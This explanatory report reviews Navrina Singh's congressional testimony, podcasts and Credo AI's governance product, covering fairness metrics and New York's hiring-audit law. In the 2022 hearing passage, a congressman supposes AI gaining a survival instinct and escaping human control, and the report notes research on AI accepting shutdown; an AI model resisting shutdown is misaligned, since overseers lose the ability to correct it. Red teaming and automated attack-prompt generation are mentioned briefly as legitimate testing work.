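# Navrina Singh's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI governance

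## Who Navrina Singh is and where she has spoken

Navrina Singh is an engineer who founded Credo AI in March 2020 and runs it as chief executive. The company sells a platform on which organisations list the AI systems they use and check them against laws, standards and their own rules. Since 2022 Singh has argued for such checks before both houses of the US Congress, on podcasts, at technology conferences and around the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. *Time* magazine put her on its TIME100 AI list in 2025. Her company sells much of what she recommends in public, which doesn't make her wrong but is a reason to know what the product does and who was questioning her.

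### Career and public offices

Singh earned a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2003. She then spent more than a decade at Qualcomm, the mobile-chip company, researching and developing wireless technology (Kumar, 2026, *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award*). Microsoft recruited her next, where she was Director of Product Development for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Her early work there included virtual agents for business customers (Crowley, 2025, *ECE alum Navrina Singh named to Time100 AI*).

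Singh traces Credo AI back to a robotics project at an earlier employer, where robots worked beside people in a manufacturing plant. In Madrona's *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, a 2023 podcast interview, she said the project made her think about how to keep people safe around machines that might go unchecked. She had the same worry when she moved to facial recognition and language models. She saw a gap, which she calls the "oversight deficit", between the engineers who built a system and the policy, risk and governance staff around it. Credo AI raised $12.8 million in a 2022 funding round. Singh said on a podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that its total funding had reached about $43 million by 2025.

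Her best-known public office is a seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The U.S. Department of Commerce named her one of the committee's first 27 members on 14 April 2022 (NIST, 2022), alongside people from Google, Anthropic, IBM, several universities and the trade-union federation AFL-CIO. Members serve three-year terms and may serve two in a row if the commerce secretary agrees, so Singh's first term ended in spring 2025 and a second would last until 2028.

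Whether she got a second term is harder to establish, and her current membership is plausible but unconfirmed. Crowley, in September 2025, and Kumar, in August 2026, both write that she serves on the committee, but short biographies like these can become outdated. For example, OECD's *Navrina Singh* still lists her on the Mozilla Foundation's board, which she joined on 22 June 2020 according to Mozilla (2020), although the foundation now lists her as a former board member. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, has no list of members and no scheduled meetings. NIST could confirm whether she is still a member, but it gives out the committee's membership only on request.

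### The terms, and what Credo AI sells

Singh uses "AI governance" for the policies, assigned responsibilities, tests and tools by which an organisation decides what its AI may do and checks that the AI stays within those limits. She distinguishes it from "responsible AI" most clearly in McKinsey's 2024 podcast *Keeping artificial intelligence real*, where she describes responsible AI as an outcome and AI governance as the practice that leads to it.

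Singh has not always kept responsible AI and AI governance apart. *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh, Founder and CEO, Credo AI* (2022), her statement to a House subcommittee, defines responsible AI as AI that performs well and is fair, transparent, safe and secure, privacy-preserving and auditable, but also counts governance as one part of responsible AI. On the Madrona podcast six months later, she described responsible AI as the "accountability aspect", the way a company puts governance into effect so that it can offer proof. Her 2024 version separates the two more clearly, but she added there that each organisation needs to define the outcome for itself. That leaves more room than a fixed list of properties does, so a company could govern its AI diligently towards a goal that outsiders find too modest.

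Suppose an employer in New York buys software that ranks job applicants. With Credo AI's product, the employer first enters the software in an AI registry, a list of every AI system it builds, buys or uses, and for what purpose. Singh puts this step first because, she says, most business leaders cannot say where their organisation uses AI. The 2026 product menu on Credo AI's website has registries for use cases, models and vendors, and a separate function for finding "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without approval.

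Next the platform attaches requirements to the tool. Credo AI packages these as "Policy Packs", which turn laws, standards and a company's own rules into two kinds of demand: measurements that the system has to meet, and steps that people have to carry out. For the applicant ranker the obvious source is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Singh named two broader sources when she described the product to Madrona:

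- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. It sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.
- The EU AI Act is binding law, in force since August 2024, which bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others that it ranks as high-risk, hiring among them. It also reaches companies outside Europe that offer their systems there.

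The next step is testing, for which Credo AI built an open-source assessment tool called Lens. Singh's 2022 testimony describes the two main ways of measuring bias. Parity of outcomes means that the system gives a benefit to different groups at the same rate. In an invented example, if the ranker shortlists 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 18%, so women are shortlisted at 0.6 times the rate of men. Parity of performance means that the system is equally accurate for each group, so a ranker that overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men would fail this test. A ranker can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Software can calculate both, but where the law isn't specific, it is largely up to the customer to decide which matters for hiring and whether 0.6 is acceptable.

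Singh told Madrona that Credo AI gets its test data in two ways. For applications with a lot of customer demand, it has worked with data vendors to create its own reference data. Where the customer mainly wants standardisation or regulatory compliance, it tests against data the customer already holds, and Singh was frank that these customers are not looking for an independent check. This is probably the most useful thing she has said in public about the product's limits, because a clean result on a customer's own data is only as reliable as that data.

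Last, the platform turns the evidence into a risk dashboard for executives, a transparency report for auditors and an impact assessment for a regulator. A transparency report covers a system's testing, performance and risks, and what the company does about those risks. Credo AI also connects to the employer's monitoring systems and repeats the checks while the tool is in use. It doesn't build or run the ranker. Singh places the product between the software that engineers use to develop models and the software that compliance departments use to manage risk.

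### The appearances and their hosts

The table covers appearances from 2022 to 2025. Singh also made her case to the Senate in 2023, and she spoke at other conferences and around Davos in 2025 and 2026. Madrona (2023) gives the date of its episode. The exact dates of the two 2024 podcasts come from directories, which sometimes show the date of a repost, but the content of both fits that year. In one, Singh mentions Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and in the other, the host refers to "this past election".

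| Date | Venue and host | Main argument or session title | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2022 | House Subcommittee on Research and Technology | Congress should require companies to report on how their AI behaves | Full prepared text by Singh, without the questions |
| 30 March 2023 | *Founded & Funded*, Madrona; Sabrina Wu | Companies should adopt generative AI, with governance keeping pace | Edited transcript |
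| 2023 | AI Governance Global, held by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association | "From Governance to Innovation: Navigating AI in the Enterprise" | Programme listing only |
| 2024 | AI Governance Global, IAPP | "Managing Regulatory Obligations through an Integrated Governance Program" | Programme listing only |
| 2024 (directory date 11 October) | *At the Edge*, McKinsey; Lareina Yee | Governance wins customers; ticking compliance boxes does not | Edited transcript |
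| 2024 (directory date 27 November) | *Pioneers of AI*, Masters of Scale; Rana el Kaliouby | Governance has to start before a product ships | Full machine transcript |
| 2025, May or later | *Inside the ICE House*, Intercontinental Exchange; Lance Glinn | AI needs an "infrastructure of trust" | Full transcript |
| 2025 | AI Governance Global North America, IAPP | "Racing to Responsible AI: Board Leadership and Oversight" | Programme listing only |

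Some announcements do not show that she spoke. Microsoft's *Navrina Singh* is only a speaker profile for its Ignite conference. Credo AI's *The AI Trust Summit 2026* advertised the company's own event in New York on 22 October 2026 before the speakers had been announced.

Congress is the only host here with no commercial stake in the conversation. The consultancy McKinsey has the clearest stake. Credo AI announced an alliance with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, in 2024, Crowley names McKinsey among Credo AI's clients, and a McKinsey partner spoke at Credo AI's 2025 summit. Neither Yee nor Singh mentions the relationship in the edited transcript. Yee mostly asked for the next step on the list, but she made one useful challenge, observing that most people would call all this a compliance function and asking Singh to explain the difference.

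Wu introduced herself as an investor at Madrona, a venture-capital firm. The episode notes mention Credo AI's funding round but don't name Madrona as a backer. Wu asked the most technical questions of the four podcast hosts. She asked what kinds of data the platform can evaluate, where the reference data come from, and whether a company could do one audit and stop. Singh made the admission about independent checks during that exchange, which suggests that a moderately persistent interviewer can get much more from her than an admiring one.

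Glinn, at the stock exchange, was the gentlest interviewer. He quoted from a press release about Credo AI's integration with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, and asked Singh what success would look like. Intercontinental Exchange adds a notice that it has not independently verified some of the information in the podcast. An exchange has an evident interest in good relations with growing private companies that may later list their shares, though nothing points to a specific deal with Credo AI.

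Singh has closer ties to the technology vendors. Microsoft is her former employer, a Credo AI partner and the partner of Credo AI's 2026 summit. Channel Insider also names IBM and Databricks among Credo AI's partners when the company launched its partner programme in 2025. Singh sat on the board of the IAPP's AI Governance Center in 2025–2026.

### Did Credo AI coin "AI governance"?

El Kaliouby, who co-founded the emotion-recognition company Affectiva, asked sensible questions about why companies resist governance and how regulators can keep up, but she did not challenge the boldest factual claim in these interviews. In Masters of Scale's *How to make AI more responsible*, Singh said that there was no market when she started and that Credo AI "created and coined the term AI governance". The transcript is automatic, but a transcription error is unlikely because Singh immediately described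 how the company spread the term among businesses and policymakers.

The claim is false. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018, nineteen months before Singh founded Credo AI. Dafoe was writing about how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI, including relations between states and the danger of an arms race, while Singh means what a bank or an employer does with its own systems. But this narrower sense also predates Credo AI. At Davos in January 2019, the government of Singapore presented its Model AI Governance Framework, which advised private companies on assigning responsibility for AI, deciding how far humans should be involved in its decisions and managing its risks.

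Singh has a better case if the claim is about a market for software. In the same answer she described persuading industry analysts that AI needed its own kind of governance tools, and analysts did come to agree. Credo AI advertises that Forrester ranked it as a leader among AI governance products in 2025, and Gartner published a market guide to such platforms that year. Those reports show that the category exists, but not who created it, and "category-defining", the phrase in Credo AI's press releases, is the company's own description. Singh was more modest in March 2023, when she told Madrona that "AI governance", "AI assurance" and "responsible AI" were all in one "soup" that companies had to sort out for themselves.

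## Testimony to Congress in 2022 and 2023

Singh testified to Congress twice. In September 2022 she asked for reporting requirements and better standards. In November 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, she also asked for a federal body with the power to regulate the largest AI models.

### The House hearing of 29 September 2022

The House Subcommittee on Research and Technology held its hearing while NIST was still drafting the AI Risk Management Framework. Singh testified alongside Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI; Charles Isbell, the dean of computing at Georgia Tech; and Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The official transcript is *Trustworthy AI* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023).

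Singh told Congress that companies should assess an AI system over its whole life, from design to daily use, because a single test shows only how the system behaves at that moment. She said the tests should fit the use, since the mistakes that matter in a cancer detector are different from those that matter in a phone's face lock. She also said companies should be required to report publicly on how their systems behave.

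Singh gave her fullest argument for the reporting requirement. In her prepared testimony, she wrote that many organisations keep their results to themselves because they don't know how those results compare with their competitors' or whether outsiders would consider them good or bad. Without published results, nobody can set a benchmark. She argued that a legal duty to report would solve this, and that regulators could then build enforceable standards from what companies disclosed.

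That is a good argument for a mandate, but it only works if the reports are comparable. Singh also wants assessors to choose from a wide variety of measures. If two lenders choose different measures, their reports won't provide a benchmark, so somebody has to standardise at least part of the report before reporting starts.

She was less careful about the economic effects of regulation. She called it "a false premise" that regulation would drive US companies abroad or make AI stagnate, and her evidence was that the companies she works with keep asking for systems that are safe, fair and compliant. But companies that talk to an AI governance vendor are a poor sample of those that might leave. She didn't make the stronger argument that a company selling to Americans has to follow American rules wherever its engineers work.

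### Why no single measure of fairness will do

Singh argued that tests should fit a system's use, and she based this argument on two measures of bias, parity of outcomes and parity of performance. For a system that predicts who will repay a loan, she applied parity of outcomes, under which the system is unfair if it rates Black women creditworthy at a much lower rate than white men. For a system that looks for tumours in CT scans, she applied parity of performance, which requires the system to be equally accurate for every group but allows it to find breast cancer far more often in women.

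A hypothetical example shows why the cancer detector needs its own measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men have cancer. A detector finds 90% of the cases in each group and raises no false alarms, so it flags 90 women and 9 men. It performs equally well for both groups but flags ten times as many women as men. To equalise the outcomes, a hospital would have to flag 81 more men, at least 80 of them healthy, or ignore 81 of the women with detected cancer.

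Mathematicians have shown that this conflict is general. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive it in a few lines. Let p be the share of a group who really qualify, which statisticians call the base rate. Let T be the share of qualified people whom the system accepts, and F the share of unqualified people whom it accepts by mistake. The share of the whole group that the system accepts is then

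q = pT + (1 − p)F.

Now suppose that T and F are the same for two groups, 0 and 1, so that performance is equal. Outcomes are equal too only if

(p₀ − p₁)(T − F) = 0.

Either the base rates are the same, or T equals F, in which case the system accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and is no better than a lottery. Greater accuracy doesn't help, since even a perfect cancer detector would flag 100 women and 10 men.

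The best-known result of this kind comes from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), which predates Singh's testimony. The paper considers three conditions for systems that give each person a probability. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance should turn out positive in each group. The other two require the same average score in both groups, one for people who turn out positive and one for people who turn out negative. No system can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal outcomes, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

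In Singh's loan example, equal approval rates can therefore have a drawback that she didn't mention. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank screening 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay a mortgage on time, and 2,000 younger workers, a tenth of whom would. If the bank passes 30% of each group and recognises 70% of the reliable payers in each, it has to pass about 26% of the unreliable younger applicants but only 10% of the unreliable experienced ones. Of the 600 younger applicants it passes, 460 would not repay on time, compared with 400 of the 1,800 experienced ones. Lending to people who can't repay may not benefit them.

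There are still reasons to look at outcomes in lending. Past discrimination may have produced some of the difference in repayment. Approvals are also easier to measure, since a lender can count them straight away but never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) includes a measure that offers a compromise by comparing approval rates only among applicants with the same credit score, although the argument then becomes whether the scores are fair.

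The mathematics therefore supports a stronger version of Singh's claim that no single definition fits every use. Someone has to choose which unfairness to accept. For loans, US regulators have since moved away from her choice. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule under which it no longer uses statistical evidence of unequal effects to identify discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it was unclear whether the courts would agree with the bureau's reading of the act.

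### What the members asked

Rep. Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, asked how Congress could write meaningful regulation when Singh wanted policymakers to establish benchmarks for fairness but also said that no single measure would fit every context. She cited NIST's work as an example of context-specific policymaking and said that transparency reporting would help with benchmarking. When LaTurner asked what Congress could do better, she recommended metrics and reporting requirements that depend on context.

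This only partly answers the question. Congress could make every lender disclose which fairness measure it used and how it scored, without choosing the measure, and the public would know more. But LaTurner had asked how to *ensure* fairness, and a lender could publish a bad score, or pick a flattering measure, and keep lending as before. NIST couldn't stop it because, as Tabassi reminded the same hearing, NIST isn't a regulator.

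Singh did not mention an authority that would pick the measure for each use. Her written testimony came closer by advising policymakers to develop context-specific rules. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was already available as an example, since it requires the audit to test for disparate impact.

Rep. Bill Foster asked whether the discussion was converging, given that AI's behaviour was becoming complex faster than anyone could categorise it. Isbell said it was not, because the problems were growing exponentially while the solutions grew only linearly. Singh thought convergence had started, but she gave weak evidence for it, namely that people were now discussing context.

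Singh's clearest disagreement was with Crenshaw, although the two never debated directly. She told Rep. Randy Feenstra, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that Credo AI wanted government standards that "mandate disclosures". Asked whether the Chamber would support an AI regulatory law, Crenshaw said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and preferred NIST's voluntary framework, but the Chamber wanted a national privacy law.

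Crenshaw (2022), in *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, argued more fully that existing laws already cover many decisions companies make with AI, and that regulators should let NIST finish before they write general rules. As a counterexample to the deadlock Singh described, Crenshaw noted that more than two dozen developers of self-driving vehicles had voluntarily sent safety self-assessments to the federal highway safety agency. So some companies will disclose without a mandate, but a voluntary scheme can't reach the developers who stay out of it, whom a regulator would most want to hear from.

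Singh and Crenshaw disagreed less than their testimony suggests. Both praised NIST and wanted rules to differ by sector, and a duty to report results is much less prescriptive than a rule about how to build a system. Crenshaw's argument for waiting also applied only until NIST finished the framework four months later.

Rep. Brad Sherman asked whether anyone was researching how to get useful computers without also getting general intelligence, self-awareness or a survival instinct, which might end human control of the planet. Tabassi knew of no such research. Isbell said that people discussed these questions all the time, but that he knew of no large research agenda on preventing general intelligence, partly because nobody knew how to build it. Both answers understated the existing work, since researchers had been publishing for several years on how to make AI systems accept being switched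 off.

Sherman invited all the witnesses to reply, but Singh did not, and she didn't address his question elsewhere in the hearing. The published record lists no written answers from her afterwards. She came closest when Rep. Jerry McNerney worried that AI would take over more and more decisions and make people irrelevant. She answered with education and retraining, which would help people whose jobs change but doesn't address who keeps control. Her testimony was about how organisations manage particular uses of AI, which doesn't easily cover a system that nobody can switch off.

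### Does responsible AI pay?

Singh told the subcommittee that responsible AI is a competitive advantage. She quoted *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), which reported that "leaders" in responsible AI were nearly three times as likely as other organisations to gain business benefits from their programmes.

The finding comes from a spring 2022 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The respondents were 1,093 executives in 96 countries, from organisations with more than $100 million in annual revenue, according to BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research Highlights* (2022). An algorithm sorted their organisations into three clusters by how widely each had rolled out its responsible AI programme and how much the programme covered. The leaders were the most mature cluster,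 16% of the sample.

The executives reported these benefits themselves. According to Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'*, an MIT Sloan School article, 41% of leaders in responsible AI reported some measurable business benefit, compared with 14% of less invested organisations. The "nearly three times" figure comes from this comparison, but most leaders did not report a benefit. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, BCG's own summary by Mills, Singer and colleagues, puts the overall ratio at only two to one, though it gives larger gaps for particular benefits. For example, half of leaders credited responsible AI with better products and services, compared with 19% of the rest.

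None of this shows that responsible AI caused the benefits. Large, well-run companies may be good at both governance and products for the same reasons. Profits from AI may also have led to the governance programme, since a company already making money from AI can afford a bigger one. An executive who has backed an expensive programme also has a motive to say it worked.

The question also favours the leaders because it is about benefits from responsible AI efforts, and a company with hardly any such efforts has little to benefit from. A gap would appear even if every dollar spent on responsible AI had the same modest return. To find out whether the spending pays off, researchers would need to follow similar companies that do and don't start a programme for several years, and compare their sales or failures instead of their opinions.

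BCG also had an interest in the survey's result. It sponsored the research, as Sayed (2022) notes in the report's Middle East edition, and Steven Mills, one of the three authors, advises BCG's clients on setting up responsible AI programmes. Singh, who cited the survey, was a vendor in the same field. The result is consistent with her claim to Congress that responsible AI "pays off", but supports it only weakly.

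### The Senate statement of 29 November 2023

In autumn 2023 four senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, held nine AI Insight Forums for their colleagues. More than 150 experts took part in the closed sessions, so there is no public record of Singh being questioned on her written statement. Her forum covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (Singh, 2023) repeats whole passages from the House testimony and adds several requests.

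She wanted impact assessments before deployment. Each would include figures for a system's performance, robustness and fairness, an explanation of how it works, and a description of its risks, including unintended ones. She also wanted disclosure at every layer of the industry, from the company that trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4) to the company that builds an application on it. This fills a gap in her 2022 proposal, because a bank that builds a loan assistant on someone else's model can't report much about the model unless the model's maker discloses that information first.

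The mandatory disclosures Singh proposed would include the percentage of investment that a company puts into AI safety and governance. Companies could easily publish this figure, but it would be hard to interpret. A company that spends $2 million of a $100 million AI budget on safety would report 2%, while one that spends $10 million of $1 billion would report only 1% despite spending five times as much. Companies could also raise their figure by relabelling ordinary testing as safety work. Customers would learn more from the other disclosures she asked for, on evaluations and on the steps taken before and after release.

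Singh proposed "AI assurance sandboxes" for companies worried about penalties. These are controlled environments where a company tests its system, gets feedback from regulators and has a grace period to meet new rules. That is reasonable while the methods are immature, as long as the system stays in the sandbox. If the public is already using the system, other people bear the risk while the company is excused from the rules, and Singh didn't say when a system would no longer qualify for the grace period.

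Her largest request was for an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post that would work alongside better-equipped existing agencies. It would oversee investment in research and development, coordinate a national AI strategy and have authority to regulate AI, including foundation models. The proposal includes an enforcer, which her reply to LaTurner lacked, but it would also make one body responsible for both promoting and restraining AI. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs for nuclear power, then broke it up in 1974, largely because the two conflicted.

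### What came of the requests

The four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a policy roadmap in May 2024. It covered Singh's themes but left out most of the binding requirements.

| Singh's request | The roadmap of May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessments before deployment | Committees should work out when to require evaluation of a model before deployment |
| Mandatory disclosure | Committees should consider legislation on public transparency requirements, with specific ones for particular uses where needed |
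| Disclosure of the share of investment spent on safety and governance | Absent |
| Test environments | Supported, along with other ways of testing for risk |
| Grace period from penalties | Absent |
| Independent agency or Cabinet-level post | Absent |

The working group also supported funding for AI work at NIST, as Singh had urged. But it leaned away from her view on how to sort risks, favouring a system based on an AI model's capabilities over one based on its use. Many experts submitted ideas, so the overlap doesn't show that she influenced the text.

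By September 2025, Congress had not turned any of these requests into a general duty on private companies. That month, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was still urging the House to settle on a national AI policy, in testimony summarised in the institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025). The closest federal measure is a White House memorandum of April 2025, which requires government agencies to complete impact assessments for their own high-impact AI but doesn't bind private companies.

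States went further. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. Texas created a sandbox where companies can test AI with temporary protection from some state penalties. Neither state adopted the spending disclosure.

### The conflict of interest

A legal duty to report would create customers for Credo AI, whose platform produces such reports. Singh did little to separate her roles as witness and vendor. In her Senate statement, she promoted Credo AI's "AI Trust Reports" as one way to provide the transparency she was recommending, called them critical for generative AI start-ups and linked to the product's web page.

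The best reply is that people with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions. Isbell told the House hearing that companies protect their systems when the market or public policy leaves them no other way to deploy. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, defended disclosures and independent audits before another House subcommittee in September 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025). A company could also meet a reporting duty with its own staff or with software from one of Singh's competitors. The most useful thing Singh told Congress was why companies keep their results private, and she may know this from her customers.

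This reply works for mandatory reporting in general, but less well for the details, where a vendor's interests can differ from the public's. Turner Lee wanted independent audits, whereas Singh asked for companies to provide evaluations of their own systems and said that the organisation building a system should be consulted about what performance is acceptable. Singh's terms suit a firm that sells to the companies being assessed. A legislator could accept her case for disclosure and still add outside auditors and a common public format, so that companies would not have to buy a governance platform.

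## Podcast interviews on what companies should do

On podcasts, Singh told people who buy and use AI what to do without waiting for the rules she asked for in Congress.

Singh's two fullest interviews, on McKinsey's *At the Edge* and on *Pioneers of AI*, date from late 2024. Sama, a data-labelling company, interviewed her on 18 November 2022, according to Metacast's *Credo AI Founder & CEO Navrina Singh* (2022). A directory dates her episode of Dan Turchin's *AI and the Future of Work*, *Navrina Singh, Founder & CEO of Credo AI, discusses AI governance & ethics* (2024), to 22 January 2024. That may be the date of a repost, because the episode description puts Credo AI's funding at just over $13 million, which also fits 2022. The description lists topics, such as how Singh would regulate AI if she ran the world, but doesn't give her answers.

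### Five steps, or three

Yee asked for concrete steps, and Singh gave McKinsey five:

1. List every place where the company uses AI.
2. Measure the risk of each system, with benchmarks and tests that match the company's values.
3. Name the people who answer for the results.
4. Put in tools that let every team do this in the same way: software for building and running models, connected to software for managing risk and compliance.
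5. Keep measuring, and change the earlier steps when the results call for it.

Singh cut the list to three steps for the chief executives in el Kaliouby's audience. They should take stock of where they use AI, get the leadership to agree on what good looks like, and then enforce that standard across the company.

The short version has the better order, because the McKinsey list has a company pick its benchmarks before deciding who is accountable for them, and someone has to pick them. But the short version leaves out the people the system affects. Singh told Yee that "impacted users" were the most important people at the table, whereas she told el Kaliouby that governance has to come from the top. Executives can easily agree on what a good hiring tool looks like without hearing from a rejected applicant.

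Neither list includes a point at which the company stops using a tool. Singh came closer in 2023, when she advised Madrona's listeners to try generative AI and the controls on it in a closed test bed before opening it to the whole organisation. She also said that nobody understood the risks of large language models and that anyone who claimed to was misinformed. If she's right, the second step is less useful than it sounds, because a company can only set benchmarks for risks it has thought of.

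El Kaliouby suggested that companies should inventory their data too. Singh replied that data carries little risk until someone uses it in an AI application. That is reasonable advice on where to start with AI, but thieves can still steal unused data.

Singh told Sama in 2022 that companies absolutely needed a chief ethics officer but probably wouldn't make it a core role within two to three years. Two years later, the new jobs she listed for McKinsey were chief AI officer and AI ethicist, which is consistent with her forecast. She then told el Kaliouby that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes the question of whether a company has a chief ethics officer. The standard requires management to assign responsibilities for AI but doesn't prescribe that title.

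### Where bias enters, and who tests for it

Singh told Yee that bias can enter a system at four stages. The first is the training data. An image generator asked for a chief executive mostly draws men because that is what it learned from the internet. The second is when a company builds an application on a general model, because a team of similar people may not notice whom the application harms. The third is testing, which can miss the problem. The fourth is after release, when the system may pick up new bias if it keeps learning from new data.

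She overstated the problem at the second stage by saying that biases built into an application can't be changed. A company can rewrite the model's instructions, filter its output or retrain it. Noticing the bias is harder, which is why her point about testers matters.

Many companies test AI systems by "red teaming", in which people try to make a system behave badly. Singh observed that recruits from one social group will test differently from a broader cross-section of society. A red team of English-speaking engineers, for instance, may never try the dialect in which a chatbot misunderstands customers. So the public learns little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a system unless the company also says who did the testing.

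Singh was excited about "rainbow teaming" as a remedy and described it as thinking like a more diverse team. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) introduced a method of that name, which uses a language model to generate attack prompts that vary in style and in the kind of harm they target. The method produces far more prompts than people could write, but it doesn't draw on anyone's experience of being harmed in these ways.

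### An applicant ranker in New York

When el Kaliouby asked what governance would look like at a bank, Singh used hiring as her example, since every industry does it. An employer that buys software to rank applicants has to make sure it doesn't exclude a group missing from its training data. Singh said that in New York, Local Law 144 requires organisations that buy such systems to do a "fairness audit".

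Her summary of New York City's AI hiring law is imprecise. The law covers tools that an employer builds as well as those it buys, and it sets three duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

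These duties apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore run the same ranker on similar applicants and only one would need an audit.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, although "fairness audit" suggests a test that a tool can fail. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US enforcement agencies have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a gap deserves suspicion. Under Local Law 144, however, an employer whose ranker shortlists women at 0.6 times the rate of men can publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it.

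For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 110 men and 90 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the impact ratio in the audit is still 0.82.

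El Kaliouby asked whether a company would engage Credo AI to make sure its hiring tools were fair and met such rules. Singh said yes and moved on to generative AI. She didn't mention that the auditor has to be independent, which means an employer can't meet the duty just by running governance software on its own tools.

#### What researchers found

In March 2023 Singh told Madrona that 16 April would show which companies took the law seriously and which were "bailing". She also asked how the city would enforce it. The city had planned to start enforcement on 15 April but moved the date to 5 July.

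For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check whether it does, so nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

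Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%.

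The bigger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to be women, and x more applicants are of unknown sex, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). For example, if a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate drops from 45% to 36% and the ratio to 0.72.

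Where audits disclosed how much data was missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in this worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, and the figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Some audits had a more basic defect in their data. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and one set consisted of applicant scores from a random-number generator.

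#### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" after staff examined its first two years, up to June 2025. They phoned the city's 311 line with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

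Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and did a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) The department refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, so enforcement depends on complaints from applicants, who mostly can't tell that a tool rejected them.

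Enforcement may be getting tougher. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, its commissioner for the past ten months. This describes the department's work in general, so it is a reason to expect more action on hiring tools, but it doesn't show that such action has increased.

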